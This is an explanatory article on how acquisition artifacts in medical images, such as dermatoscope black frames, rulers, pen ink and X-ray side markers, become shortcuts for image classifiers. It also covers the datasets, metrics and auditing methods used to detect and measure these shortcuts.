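# Black frames and other acquisition artifacts as shortcuts in medical image classifiers

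## Black frames, rulers and other marks that imaging equipment leaves

An acquisition artifact is a visible mark in a medical image that comes from the equipment or the process of taking the image, not from the patient's disease. A much-studied example in photographs of skin lesions is the black frame, a dark border that may be round, rectangular or a gradual darkening toward the edge. Dermatologists ignore the frame, but an image classifier, a program that assigns a diagnosis to an image, can learn to rely on it if it appears more often with one diagnosis than another.

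Mikołajczyk, Grochowski and Kwasigroch (2020), in *Towards explainable classifiers using the counterfactual approach*, illustrate the effect of a black border with one benign lesion. Their classifier gave the original photograph a score of 0.1, on a scale from 0 (benign) to 1 (malignant) with 0.5 as the dividing line. When they added a black border, the score rose to 0.89, although the lesion itself looked the same. The example is meant to explain their method, and its change of 0.79 is larger than any they measured in a benign lesion. The largest measured change was about 0.64, which would still move a lesion from 0.1 past the dividing line.

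### How a dermatoscope produces a black frame

A dermatoscope is a magnifier for looking at skin. *Skin cancer detection using non-invasive techniques* describes the conventional design as a tenfold magnifier, a light source, a transparent plate and a layer of liquid between the device and the skin. The liquid reduces reflections from the outermost layer of skin that would otherwise hide the pigment underneath. Newer devices reduce these reflections with polarised light and can work without the liquid, and some don't touch the skin. To keep a record, the doctor attaches a camera or a phone.

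A black frame appears because the round lens projects a bright disc, but the camera stores a rectangular picture. Suppose the picture is 4 units wide and 3 high, with a diagonal of 5, and the disc is centered in it. If the disc is at least 5 units across, it fills the picture and there is no frame. Between 4 and 5 units, only the four corners are dark, which is why the round kind of black frame is called a dark corner (some studies call it vignetting). Between 3 and 4 units, the dark area also runs along the full left and right sides. At exactly 3 units, the whole disc just fits, and 41 percent of the picture is black.

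Zooming in enlarges the disc, which gives the photographer a good deal of control over the frame. With a large lesion, however, a dermatologist who zooms in far enough to lose the dark corners may no longer get the whole lesion into the picture, whatever the model of dermatoscope (Pewton, Cassidy and colleagues, 2023). Price does not reliably indicate how easily the corners can be removed, since one of the cheapest devices, the DermLite HÜD, gives a rectangular view that makes this easy. *BCN20000* (Hernández-Pérez, Combalia and colleagues, 2024) describes a Barcelona hospital collection in which some lesions are too large for the opening of the device and about a fifth of the images have a dark frame. Whether an image has a frame can therefore depend on the size of the lesion, and it certainly depends on the habits of the clinic.

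Yap's *Revealing the Myths of Pre-Processing and Augmentation in Skin Images* sorts dark corners by the share of the picture they cover: small from 1 to 24 percent, medium from 25 to 49, and large from 50 upward, with a leftover class for those below 1 percent. The largest disc that fits in a 4-by-3 picture leaves a medium dark corner. Reducing the disc's diameter by 8 percent makes the dark corner large, so a small change in zoom can move an image from one class to the next.

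Cropping changes the frame again. A crop that stays inside the disc removes the frame, a looser one leaves dark corners, and an off-centre one can leave darkness on one side only. In *The HAM10000 dataset, a large collection of multi-source dermatoscopic images*, Tschandl, Rosendahl and Kittler (2018) cropped old slides and the pictures from one digital system by hand to 800 by 600 pixels, with the lesion in the centre. Hernández-Pérez and colleagues used software that finds the bright region, fits an ellipse to it and derives a rectangle from the ellipse. The software crops to that rectangle if the inside and the outside differ enough in brightness.

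Straight-edged frames can appear when a slide scan takes in the edge of the mount, or when software pads a picture with black to give it a standard shape. Gradual darkening comes from uneven lighting or from light that falls off toward the rim of the lens. Exposure settings can also produce a black background. When a non-contact dermatoscope photographs an ear, for example, they can turn everything behind the ear black. Studies do not all define these artifacts the same way. Mikołajczyk-Bareła, Ferlin and Grochowski (2023), in *Targeted Data Augmentation for bias mitigation*, use "frames" and "dark corners" as synonyms and include rectangular edges, vignettes and white round markings.

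All of these are mixed together in the ISIC archive, the International Skin Imaging Collaboration's public collection of skin lesion images, which supplies most research datasets in this field. According to Pewton and colleagues, the archive holds slide scans, video stills and photographs taken through lenses 10 to 30 millimetres across, some of which were scratched or dirty.

### Rulers, bubbles, ink, patches and marks in other kinds of imaging

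Rulers appear in dermoscopic images as a matter of good practice. *Dermoscopy practice guidelines for use in telemedicine* (Camaj Deda, Goldberg and colleagues, 2022) calls for a scale to track a lesion's dimensions over time. It recommends a digital scale over a physical ruler, which the user may place badly or lay over relevant skin. A digital scale usually becomes a burned-in mark, which is text, a scale or a symbol stored in the image's pixels. The scale's appearance varies by manufacturer, and Winkler, Kommoss and colleagues used this variation to examine a marketed classifier in *Association between different scale bars in dermoscopic images and diagnostic performance*.

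The liquid under the plate also leaves marks. *Tips and tricks in the dermoscopy of pigmented lesions* lists synthetic oil, ultrasound gel, alcoholic disinfectant and water as the usual choices. Air trapped in the liquid shows up as bright round bubbles with sharp edges, and the rim of the gel can form a bright ring near the border of the picture, where a dark corner would be. Alcohol-based fluid keeps bubbles to a minimum, according to *Automatic Segmentation of Dermoscopic Images by Iterative Classification*. Tschandl and colleagues excluded images in which bubbles obstructed the view but deliberately kept those with hair.

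Ink comes from the clinician's pen. In *Toward Artifact-Free Dermoscopy*, Wegley, Hoog and colleagues (2026) found it in red, blue, purple, green and black, on the skin, on hair and sometimes on the lesion itself.

Several thousand ISIC images also show large coloured patches next to the lesion, and researchers disagree about what these are. *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models* (Nauta, Walsh and colleagues, 2021) describes them as colour calibration charts, while *DermArtifactDB* (Gómez-Martínez, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues, 2026) describes them as adhesive markers stuck on the skin during imaging.

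X-ray and ultrasound images also contain such marks. Radiographers place a lead L or R beside the patient to identify the side of the body, and hospitals differ in the style and position of these letters. Ultrasound machines add the institution's name, the date and a depth scale to the image. They also draw small crosses, which the operator places at the two ends of a structure to measure its length.

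### Equipment, clinicians and treatment

A doctor can't tell from a dark corner, a bubble or a side marker whether the patient is ill. Ink is a harder case because clinicians use it to outline areas of interest after looking at the lesion. Its presence therefore partly reflects their suspicion, and a score that rises with ink is partly based on the doctor's own opinion. Measuring crosses in ultrasound are similar, because the machine draws them on a structure that an operator already thought worth measuring.

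A chest drain is a tube that lets air or fluid out of the chest. On an X-ray of a collapsed lung, it means that someone has already found the problem and begun to treat it. A classifier can use the drain much as it uses a ruler, and the result is as useless for finding new cases. But the drain is not an acquisition artifact, because it is inside the patient, every X-ray machine would show it, and the radiologist needs to see it.

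What should be removed depends on these differences. Cropping out a black frame does no harm if the lesion lies well inside the crop, but Pewton and colleagues warn that a simple rectangular crop can remove lesion detail when the lesion is off-centre or extends past the crop's edge. Removing ink on top of a lesion is worse, because the software has to make up the pixels underneath. Erasing a chest drain would falsify the patient's record, so it is better to leave the image unchanged and test the classifier on patients who have not yet been treated. Hair, one of the seven artifacts Gómez-Martínez and colleagues list, is also part of the patient, although it can obstruct the image as a ruler does.

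### How a classifier learns a shortcut

Most of these classifiers are convolutional neural networks, which pass an image through many layers of adjustable filters and output a score. Petrie, Larson and colleagues (2021) describe the usual procedure in *Quantifying acceptable artefact ranges for dermatologic classification algorithms*. Developers give the network images and their diagnoses, the network adjusts over many rounds, and it then assigns the most probable label to new images.

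The Barcelona baseline models are a typical case. Hernández-Pérez and colleagues started from networks already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. They used 75 percent of their data for training, 5 percent for deciding when to stop training and 20 percent for testing. Training reduces the cross-entropy loss. For two classes and a malignancy score *s* between 0 and 1, the loss is −ln(*s*) on a malignant image and −ln(1 − *s*) on a benign one. A malignant image with a score of 0.9 adds 0.11 to the total, and one with a score of 0.1 adds 2.30. The loss depends only on the score and the label, not on where in the picture the evidence was, so a model can lower it by using a border just as it can by using a feature of the lesion.

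A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no medical bearing on it. In the ISIC images that Nauta and colleagues downloaded, for example, 8,973 of 19,298 benign lesions had a coloured patch beside them and none of the 2,506 malignant lesions did. A classifier could therefore label 41 percent of the collection correctly from the patch alone. Petrie and colleagues noticed in early experiments that their networks had learned to use these patches as cues, and they cropped the images by hand partly for that reason.

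Testing on a random split of the same dataset does not reveal this problem. Nauta and colleagues followed common practice and split their images at random, using 80 percent for training and 20 percent for testing. Both parts then have the same mixture of patches and diagnoses, so the rule learned in training also works in the test and raises the reported accuracy. The error appears only when a malignant lesion is next to a patch, which can easily happen in a clinic where nobody knows the diagnosis yet. Mikołajczyk and colleagues make the same objection to any performance figures from a test set with the same bias as the training set.

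### Scores, thresholds and what the usual measures miss

The malignancy score is the classifier's output, between 0 and 1. A lesion counts as malignant if its score is above the threshold, which is usually 0.5. The invented counts below show how 100 malignant and 100 benign lesions might score.

| Malignancy score | Malignant lesions | Benign lesions |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.25 | 5 | 60 |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | 15 | 25 |
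| 0.5 to 0.75 | 30 | 10 |
| Above 0.75 | 50 | 5 |

Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases that the classifier labels diseased. At a threshold of 0.5 it is 30 plus 50 out of 100, or 80 percent. Specificity is the share of benign cases that it labels benign, here 60 plus 25 out of 100, or 85 percent. Lowering the threshold raises sensitivity but reduces specificity. At 0.25, sensitivity is 95 percent and specificity is 60 percent. Petrie and colleagues therefore fix the sensitivity first, at a level typical of dermatologists (84 percent in their melanoma task), and then report the specificity at that level.

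The area under the curve (AUC) does not depend on the choice of threshold. The curve plots sensitivity against the share of benign lesions wrongly flagged, for every possible threshold. The area under it equals the chance that a random malignant lesion scores higher than a random benign one, with ties counted as half. The table gives 10,000 such pairs. The malignant lesion falls in a higher band in 8,200 of them, and both lesions fall in the same band in 1,225, so the AUC is 0.88, compared with 0.5 for random guessing.

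Now suppose that a black frame raises any score by one band, and that the same classifier scores the same lesions in three cases. If all 200 pictures have a frame and their ranking stays the same, the AUC stays at 0.88, but specificity at the 0.5 threshold drops from 85 to 60 percent, and 25 more people with harmless moles get a false alarm. If only the malignant lesions have frames, the AUC rises to 0.95 and the classifier looks better than it is. If the classifier moves to a clinic where only the benign lesions have frames, the AUC falls to about 0.73.

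Bissoto, Fornaciali and colleagues (2019), in *(De)Constructing Bias on Skin Lesion Datasets*, gradually removed the medically meaningful information from skin images and measured how well networks could still classify them. According to Mikołajczyk and colleagues, networks trained and tested on images with every lesion blacked out still reached an AUC above 0.73, only about ten points below the figure for intact images. Replacing the lesion-shaped masks with plain boxes, which also hide the outline, made almost no difference. This suggests that much of a good AUC can come from outside the lesion. However, a box may still reveal the lesion's approximate size, so artifacts may not account for all of the 0.73. The result also doesn't identify which of the remaining features the networks used, since the surrounding skin, the borders and the rulers were all still in the images.

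## Finding out which artifacts a dataset contains

A developer or auditor can look for artifacts in two ways. The first is to label each image with the artifacts it contains from a list of known ones, which gives a count for each listed artifact but misses any others. The second is to study a trained classifier for signs that it responds to an unlisted artifact. This can reveal artifacts nobody expected, but each candidate has to be tested before it is confirmed.

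### Labelling known artifacts

Earlier artifact labels covered small samples or came from software. Gómez-Martínez and colleagues report that Bissoto, Valle and Avila labelled 2,594 images from ISIC 2018 and 872 from a dermoscopy atlas by hand in 2020. A 2022 follow-up trained classifiers on those labels and ran them over ISIC 2019, but no expert validated the output.

DermArtifactDB, which Gómez-Martínez and colleagues published in October 2026, gives each of its 20,211 images seven yes-or-no labels, for hair, dark corners, gel border, gel bubbles, ruler markings, ink markings and patches. An artifact counts as present if any part of it is visible, even one thin hair or a single ruler tick. Of the images, 19,000 come from ISIC 2019, a dataset built for a skin lesion classification challenge; 1,011 come from Derm7pt, which draws on a dermoscopy atlas; and 200 come from PH2, the collection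 of a single Portuguese hospital.

Two automatic systems labelled the images separately. The first has three detectors for each artifact and labels the artifact as present when at least two detect it. Most of these detectors use classical image processing, which applies fixed rules about colour, brightness and shape. The ruler detectors, for example, search for straight line segments and keep those within 10 degrees of the most common direction. The ink detectors search for blue and bluish-black pixels, so they are poorly suited to detecting the red and green ink that Wegley and colleagues found in ISIC 2019. For hair, the system uses three neural networks, each of which labels hair as present only when it covers more than 3 percent of the image, a much higher threshold than the written criterion of one visible hair.

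The dark-corner detectors work on the edge of the picture. Each one converts the image to a different colour space, a way of encoding colour that separates brightness from hue, and marks the dark pixels near the border. It then divides the image into quadrants and calculates for each row and column along the border:

*f*<sub>border</sub> = number of dark pixels in the row or column ÷ number of pixels in the row or column

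The border region counts as dark if *f*<sub>border</sub> is at least 0.01, which is eight dark pixels in a row of 800. Gómez-Martínez and colleagues chose this threshold after trying values from 0.005 to 0.05.

This rule is very sensitive. In a picture 4 units wide and 3 high, a centred bright disc 4.9 units across misses only the tips of the corners, leaving less than 0.1 percent of the picture black. Yet about 3 percent of the top row is dark, three times the threshold. A low threshold catches faint dark corners, but a dark lesion that runs to the edge can also trigger the rule. The vote among the three detectors probably offers limited protection against this, because all three detect low brightness and a dark lesion is dark in every colour space.

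The second system is C-Tran, a transformer neural network that estimates the probabilities of all seven artifacts together and reports those at 0.5 or above. During training, the developers hid some of each image's labels so that the network had to infer them from the picture and the remaining labels. This teaches it which artifacts tend to occur together, such as gel borders and gel bubbles. That can help it detect faint marks, but it could also lead the network to report a gel border mainly because it has detected bubbles.

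Gómez-Martínez and colleagues kept a label when the two systems agreed on it. When the systems disagreed, as they did on 6.71 percent of the labels in ISIC 2019 and 5.45 percent in Derm7pt, a computer-vision researcher and a dermatologist each looked at the image and chose a label, then discussed any differences. The two experts reviewed all of PH2.

Before any discussion, the experts agreed on 94.3 percent of 10,711 decisions. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.88 overall, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means complete agreement. It was 0.96 for dark corners, 0.76 for gel bubbles and 0.69 for gel borders, which annotators can confuse with large bubbles or with dark corners in the same part of the picture. Dark corners were harder for software, and the two systems disagreed about them in 2,438 ISIC 2019 images, roughly one in eight. However, the experts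 could see the automatic predictions while they worked, so some of their agreement may come from following the same predictions.

A high kappa also doesn't measure the accuracy of labels that no person reviewed, so Gómez-Martínez and colleagues checked a random sample of labels on which the systems had agreed. In ISIC 2019 they corrected 110 of 3,990 labels (2.76 percent), of which 71 were false positives and 39 were false negatives. If the same rate holds for the unchecked remainder, more than 3,000 ISIC 2019 labels are still wrong. Disagreement was higher in PH2, where expert labels made independently of the two systems contradicted 74 of the 1,343 labels on which the systems agreed (5.51 percent). Gel bubbles, dark corners and hair accounted for most of the corrections in the random samples, so the dark-corner label is less reliable than its kappa suggests.

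### How frequency differs between datasets

The three collections contain very different mixtures of artifacts. The table gives the percentage of images with each of the three most common ones.

| Artifact | ISIC 2019 | PH2 | Derm7pt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark corners | 32.7 | 92.0 | 1.7 |
| Hair | 56.8 | 37.5 | 64.8 |
| Gel bubbles | 37.2 | 34.0 | 76.2 |

Rulers appear in 20.3 percent of ISIC 2019 images and in no PH2 images. Such differences limit how each collection can be used. PH2 has only 16 images without dark corners, too few to test how a classifier performs without them. Derm7pt has only about 17 images with dark corners, which gives a network very few examples of them to train on. Pooling collections can also make dark corners predict melanoma, even if the two are unrelated within each source. This happens when one source has higher rates of both than another.

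### Why two counts of ISIC 2019 disagree

Wegley and colleagues went through all 25,331 images of the ISIC 2019 training set and drew masks, separate black-and-white images that mark the pixels an artifact covers. For vignetting, annotators laid a white layer over the photograph, placed a black circle on it and adjusted the circle until it covered the unaffected part, leaving only the vignetting white. Two reviewers then checked the complete set and corrected circles that were too small or too large.

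The result was 9,187 vignetted images, or 36.3 percent, compared with 32.7 percent in DermArtifactDB. One reason for the gap is that Gómez-Martínez and colleagues labelled only 19,000 images for DermArtifactDB, about 6,200 of them as vignetted. If those 19,000 are part of the larger set and both teams applied the same standard, 47 percent of the images they left out would have to be vignetted.

That is possible, but the standards also differ. DermArtifactDB requires a continuous dark area that touches the border and excludes pictures that are underexposed all over. Wegley and colleagues used a broader category that included shadows as well as darkened corners and circular vignetting. They also checked every image by eye, while most DermArtifactDB labels come from two programs that agreed.

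The number of images cannot fully explain the difference in ruler counts. Wegley and colleagues found 3,445 images with ruler marks in the full set, while DermArtifactDB has about 3,860 in its smaller one. Counting a single visible tick as a ruler would raise the DermArtifactDB figure, as would straight hairs that the line detectors mistake for a scale. Reports of an artifact's frequency should therefore include the definition used.

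Masks also show how much of an image is dark, which presence labels don't. DermArtifactDB labels an image "yes" whether 0.1 percent or 41 percent of it is dark, although a classifier may react quite differently to the two. An auditor can divide the number of white pixels in a mask by the total to get the covered share, then sort images into size classes such as Yap's. But a circle, which fits a dark corner well, fits a rectangular frame badly, and where lighting fades gradually, the annotator has to choose a sharp boundary that isn't in the picture.

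### What a heatmap can and cannot show

Most discovery methods begin with a heatmap (also called an attribution map or saliency map), which colours each pixel by its influence on the classifier's score. Layer-wise relevance propagation is a common way to compute one. It works backwards through the network from the score, dividing the score at each layer among the inputs that produced it, until every pixel has a positive or negative share.

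A heatmap is good at showing location. If it highlights the border of a skin image or a side marker in the corner of an X-ray, that is evidence that the pixels there affected the score. But a highlighted border doesn't show whether the classifier responded to the darkness, the curved edge or something else in the same place. Janizek, Lateef and colleagues (2026) make this point about objects in general in *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models*, and add that some properties have no location to highlight. Overall brightness is one such property, and a mild, gradual darkening is nearly another.

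An unremarkable heatmap does not show that a classifier is free of shortcuts. Rahman, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals*, review earlier tests with known answers. In one, Adebayo and colleagues planted a false signal in the training data and found that common explanation methods did not reliably reveal it. In another, a team also led by Adebayo replaced a network's learned weights with random ones and found that some kinds of heatmap stayed the same, which means those heatmaps cannot be showing what the network learned.

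### GEBI: grouping images together with their heatmaps

Reading thousands of heatmaps one by one is slow, and a person may overlook a pattern that runs through many of them. Mikołajczyk and colleagues developed GEBI (Global Explanations for Bias Identification) to sort them into groups first. It works as follows:

1. Select images of one class, for example only benign lesions.
2. Compute a heatmap for each image.
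3. Standardise the images and heatmaps in the same way, including their contrast.
4. Reduce each image to 10 numbers and each heatmap to 20 with Isomap, an algorithm that tries to keep similar items close together.
5. Join the two sets, so that 30 numbers describe both the picture and the classifier's response to it.
6. Sort these descriptions into clusters.
7. Look at the clusters, form a hypothesis about what the images in each have in common and test it.

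Including the picture matters more than the order of steps 4 and 5. An older method, Spectral Relevance Analysis, clustered only shrunken heatmaps. If a classifier responds to a ruler at the bottom of one image and an unusual part of the lesion at the bottom of another, the two heatmaps can look much the same, and the difference is visible only in the pictures. Shrinking is also a problem because it erases small details and leaves the general colours, which are similar for most lesions.

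Mikołajczyk and colleagues applied GEBI to a skin lesion classifier with an AUC of 0.869 and chose four clusters. The first contained mostly dark lesions with clear outlines, the second strongly textured lesions, and the third images with round or rectangular black frames. The fourth contained mainly light-coloured lesions, often with a ruler, a single hair or blue markings. When the team clustered only the heatmaps, again using Isomap to reduce their dimensionality, images with black frames appeared in all four clusters. When they clustered only the pictures, the groups followed colour. In this dataset, the frames formed their own group only when the algorithm used both the heatmaps and the pictures.

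The third cluster is still weak evidence that the classifier relied on frames. Black frames make pictures look alike, so they could group images together even if the classifier responded only slightly to them. The number of clusters is also a choice, and a different number might have split up the framed images or merged them with others. The team treated reliance on frames as a hypothesis and tested it by adding frames to other images.

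### OSCAR: comparing the heatmaps of three models

GEBI relies on a person to see the artifact and interpret it. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) presents OSCAR, a method for cases in which the cue may be invisible to people. OSCAR requires three models: the one being audited, one trained for the same diagnosis on balanced data, and one trained to predict the suspected attribute instead of the disease.

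OSCAR divides the images into regions, ranks the regions in each heatmap by importance, and takes each region's median rank over the test set to produce one ranking per model. Its main measure is a partial correlation, which measures how similarly the suspect model and the attribute model rank regions after removing what the balanced model explains. The regions that contribute most to the correlation indicate where the shortcut lies.

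Achara and colleagues trained networks to diagnose pleural effusion (fluid around the lung) from chest X-rays. In the most skewed training set, 4,975 images of women showed an effusion and 25 did not, while for men the numbers were reversed. The effusion model's partial correlation with a model that predicted sex was 0.90 to 0.92 for one network design and 0.76 to 0.80 for another, and it fell as the training data became more balanced. With balanced data, the first network relied much less on sex but still encoded it. A simple classifier could read the patient's sex from the network's internal activity with an AUC of 0.909, compared with 0.924 when the data were most skewed.

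An auditor could apply OSCAR to dark corners by training the third model on labels such as those in DermArtifactDB, but the published experiments concern sex rather than equipment marks. The method also requires roughly aligned images, so that a given region shows the same thing in each. Skin images may not meet this requirement because lesions vary in size and position, although borders always lie at the edge. OSCAR can locate and confirm a suspected shortcut, but the auditor must already know which attribute to test. Poor underlying heatmaps also produce poor results.

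### Ranking thousands of named concepts

Visual concept ranking, a method developed by Janizek and colleagues, produces a ranked list of concepts. It was designed for multimodal models, which take both text and images and answer in text. An auditor supplies a set of images and a long vocabulary, such as the 20,000 most common English words plus medical terms. A separate image-text matching program scores how well each word fits each image. For each word, a regression finds the direction in the model's internal activity associated with a higher score. The method then calculates how much a small step in that direction would change the model's output, such as the probability of "malignant". The words with the largest statistically significant effects rank highest. Because many of the 20,000 words would pass an ordinary significance test by chance, the threshold for each word is 0.05 divided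 by the number of words.

The final step distinguishes this method from a test for correlation. Suppose a model ignores side markers, but most pneumonia X-rays in the auditor's hospital have one. The model's pneumonia scores will then be higher on images with a marker, and a method that only compares images with outputs will wrongly identify the marker as the cause.

Janizek and colleagues tested this by training models on simple drawings in which a feature, such as a particular colour or shape, had a strong negative association with the label. They then audited the models on drawings in which the association was positive. Visual concept ranking gave the correct direction of the feature's effect in 92 percent of 60 trials. A baseline that used only correlations was right in 18 percent, because its results mostly reflected the association in the audit drawings. For features whose association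 stayed the same, both methods were right at least 98 percent of the time.

In a separate test with eight pairs of features, the method's scores followed the true effects well for six pairs, but not for the two that concerned position, left against right and top against bottom. This matters for black frames, because position is much of what distinguishes a frame from a lesion. Dark pixels may be pigment in the middle of the picture but are usually equipment at the edge, so the word "dark" doesn't separate the two. The method might still find frames, because a frame also has a recognisable shape and the failed tests concerned which half of the picture an oval was in. Janizek and colleagues did not test borders, and their skin images were ordinary clinical photographs rather than dermatoscope pictures. Heatmaps show position well, which is a good reason to use them alongside this method.

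The concept words also need to be checked against the images they match. In the skin images, "tattoo" and "Purpura/Petechiae" (small bleeds under the skin) ranked high as signs of malignancy, but the images that best matched these concepts showed blue or purple ink from a clinician's pen. An auditor who read only the list of words would have missed the ink. The team then drew such marks on generated pictures of plain skin. As predicted, the marks raised the model's malignancy probability, on darker skin whether or not the prompt included example cases, and on lighter skin only when it included none. On chest X-rays, "wiring" meant pacemaker wires and monitoring leads. The method also needs access to the model's internal calculations, so it can't be used on commercial models that return only an answer.

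In *ICON decomposition*, Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) show that a concept method can assign importance to an artifact that a skin-image classifier never learned to use. They trained a network on ISIC 2019, then audited it with images to which they had added an artificial microscope-lens mark, more often to melanomas. The mark was absent from the training images, so the network could not have learned to rely on it. A linear probe, which tests whether a simple classifier can detect a concept in the network's internal activity, still assigned the mark up to 12 percent of the total importance, while ICON assigned it less than 1 percent in the last two layers.

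ICON divides the variation in each layer's activity among the listed concepts and the diagnosis, accounting for their overlap. The mark was detectable in the early layers of both this network and one trained to use it as a shortcut, but it remained prominent up to the output only in the second. ICON also reports the share of variation that no listed concept explains. A large share may mean that the list is missing an artifact, or that the network encodes a listed concept in a way that a linear method can't capture.

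### Generated counterfactual images

Another approach is to find out how an image would have to change for the classifier to change its answer. DeGrave, Cai and colleagues used it in *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration* to audit five dermatology classifiers, including two smartphone apps. For each classifier, they trained programs to redraw a skin image in two versions, one that the classifier labels benign and one that it labels malignant. The programs had to keep both versions realistic and close to the original, and change only what affected the classifier's score. Two dermatologists then examined thousands of these pairs without knowing which version was which, and recorded how they differed.

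The most common difference was darker pigment in the lesion, which dermatologists also take seriously. But the pairs also differed in the hair, brown spots and pinkness of the surrounding skin. The pinkness often covered the whole image evenly, as it would under different lighting or camera settings. To check this, DeGrave and colleagues shifted the colour of 20,260 ISIC images directly. One classifier, DeepDerm, gave pinker images lower malignancy scores, while the app Scanoma gave them higher ones, as the redrawn pairs had suggested. A list of seven artifacts or a set of heatmaps would probably miss colour balance, because it isn't an object that can be labelled or confined to one part of the image.

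The number of times the dermatologists noted a difference is only a rough guide to its importance, because it also depends on how many images the attribute applies to, how readily the program redraws it and how easily a person notices it. An artifact they rarely noted could still have a large effect where it occurs.

Rahman and colleagues tested a related kind of audit on classifiers for which they knew the correct result. Their image generator has seven controls, each meant to add or remove one structure that dermatologists look for, but the controls also changed other structures. Turning up the pigmentation control raised a separate program's measurement of pigmentation by 3.2 standard deviations and its measurement of blue-whitish veil, another sign of melanoma, by 7.2. If a classifier's output changes in response to that control, the auditor can't tell which of the two caused the change.

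Even so, the audit identified the right structure in all 16 classifiers that the team had trained on carefully matched images to detect a single structure. A standard concept method identified it in 11. The team also trained 18 classifiers on shuffled diagnoses, which contain nothing to learn, and these too showed statistically significant reactions. An auditor therefore has to compare the size of any significant reaction with the reactions of such classifiers. None of the seven controls was an equipment mark, so the test does not establish how well generated images would expose a black frame. Someone who already suspects a frame has little need for a generator, though, because a frame is easy to draw.

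### Turning a discovery into labels

A newly discovered artifact has no labels, and without them nobody can count it. Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025), in *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, describe a way to label it without inspecting every image. An annotator starts with a few examples, perhaps from one of the clusters or outliers that a discovery method produced. From these the software computes a direction **h** in the network's internal activity that separates images with the artifact from images without it. For any other image *x* with activity **a**(*x*), the score is

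*s* = **h** · **a**(*x*)

A high score means the image probably contains the artifact. The annotator checks the highest-scoring images and corrects their labels, the software recomputes the direction, and the cycle repeats. A heatmap of this score, rather than of the diagnosis, can then outline the artifact in each image and supply a mask. Pahde and colleagues show such masks for rulers and adhesive bandages on skin and for pacemakers in chest X-rays. A slight shift in colour or brightness from a different scanner has no outline, so the method can rank images by such a shift but cannot produce a useful mask for it.

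The ranking depends on what the network has encoded, so images with a faint or unusual frame may score low. An annotator who looks only at the top of the list will miss them. Checking a random sample of the remaining images gives an estimate of how many were missed.

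## Measuring whether an artifact goes with a diagnosis

Once the images have artifact labels, an auditor can easily calculate how often each artifact appears with each diagnosis. A difference between these rates is harder to interpret, because it can come from the patients, the doctors or the way the dataset was assembled.

### How a meaningless mark comes to predict a diagnosis

Clinics differ in their equipment and their patients. A cancer centre may photograph through a round lens and see many melanomas, while a screening practice uses a device with a rectangular view and sees mostly harmless moles. Bissoto (2024), in *Guiding Models to Mitigate Bias in Skin Lesion Analysis*, draws this as a causal graph. The patient's condition determines the lesion's features and the biopsy result, and how the hospital takes pictures determines the artifacts. Choosing which hospitals to include in the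 dataset links the artifacts to the diagnoses, which is a form of selection bias.

A frame can also correlate with cancer within a single clinic, because melanomas are often larger than ordinary moles and large lesions are harder to photograph without dark corners. The frame is then an indirect sign of lesion size, which is medically relevant, but a poor one because equipment and cropping also affect the frame.

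Doctors also document suspicious lesions more closely. They may take an extra close-up with a different attachment, add a scale or draw on the skin, and Janizek and colleagues note that skin markings may be associated with more severe lesions. But Bissoto reports that pen marks in the training data of the 2019 ISIC challenge were more common with actinic keratosis, a scaly patch that can become cancerous, and with basal cell carcinoma. Classifiers detected 53 percent of melanomas with pen marks, compared with about 70 percent on average. An association therefore has to be stated for particular diagnoses, since a mark associated with malignancy in general may still be evidence against melanoma.

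Finally, developers who are short of malignant images often take them from another dataset. Any visible difference between the two datasets then predicts the diagnosis. Nguyen, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Learning via Conditional Prevalence Adjustment*, grouped images from the ISIC archive into ten batches by place and time. The share of melanomas ranged from 0.0 percent in a Massachusetts batch of 9,251 images to 40.4 percent in a Barcelona batch of 7,063. A mark found only in the Massachusetts batch would therefore predict almost perfectly that an image does not show melanoma.

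### How pooling two clinics creates an association

Suppose clinic A supplies 1,000 images, all with a black frame, and 40 percent of them show malignant lesions. Clinic B supplies 4,000 images without frames, and 5 percent of them show malignant lesions.

| | Malignant | Benign |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A, all with frames | 400 | 600 |
| Clinic B, none with frames | 200 | 3,800 |
| Pooled | 600 | 4,400 |

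Within each clinic, the frame can't help predict the diagnosis, because either every image has a frame or none does. In the pooled dataset, 400 of 600 malignant images (66.7 percent) have a frame, compared with 600 of 4,400 benign ones (13.6 percent), so frames are about 4.9 times as common on malignant images. A classifier that used only the frame would have an AUC of 0.77 on the pooled data and 0.5 in each clinic.

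Real datasets contain associations of this strength. In the public mammography collection CMMD, the prefix of the patient identifier shows which sub-collection an image belongs to. *Label leakage through file headers* (2026) reports that this prefix alone predicts malignancy with an AUC of 0.7753. The identifier isn't part of a network's input, but the network can use any visible difference between the sub-collections in the same way.

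*When More is Less* (Compton, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tested whether networks trained on images pooled from different hospitals use the hospital as a shortcut to the diagnosis. The team used four public chest X-ray datasets and nine diagnostic labels to compare networks trained on one hospital's images with networks trained on two. They tested each network on both hospitals and recorded the lowest accuracy among four groups, the diseased and the healthy patients at each hospital. Adding the second hospital's images lowered this accuracy in 43 percent of the comparisons, even though the test included that hospital. When the training sets were kept the same size, the accuracy fell in 51 percent.

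The errors mostly fit the pattern that a hospital shortcut would produce. In 37 of the 47 comparisons that got worse, accuracy rose for diseased patients at the hospital with more disease and for healthy patients at the other, and fell for the remaining patients. Extra data almost always helped with an enlarged heart and often hurt with pneumonia, although the hospitals differed considerably in how common both were. Compton and colleagues suggest that pneumonia is harder to recognise, which makes a clue about the hospital more useful. A strong association in the data therefore makes a shortcut possible, but whether a network uses it depends partly on how hard the real task is.

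### The artifact ratio and the class ratio

Mikołajczyk-Bareła, Ferlin and Grochowski (2025), in *Targeted Data Augmentation for Improving Model Robustness*, define two measures. The artifact ratio is the share of images in one class that have the artifact:

artifact ratio = images in the class with the artifact ÷ images examined in the class

The class ratio compares two classes:

class ratio = artifact ratio of malignant images ÷ artifact ratio of benign images

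A class ratio of 1 means that the artifact is equally common in both classes. The pooled clinics above have a class ratio of 4.9. Each artifact ratio is calculated from the images of only one class, so randomly discarding half of the benign images does not change the class ratio. Balancing the number of images per class therefore does not remove the association between the artifact and the diagnosis.

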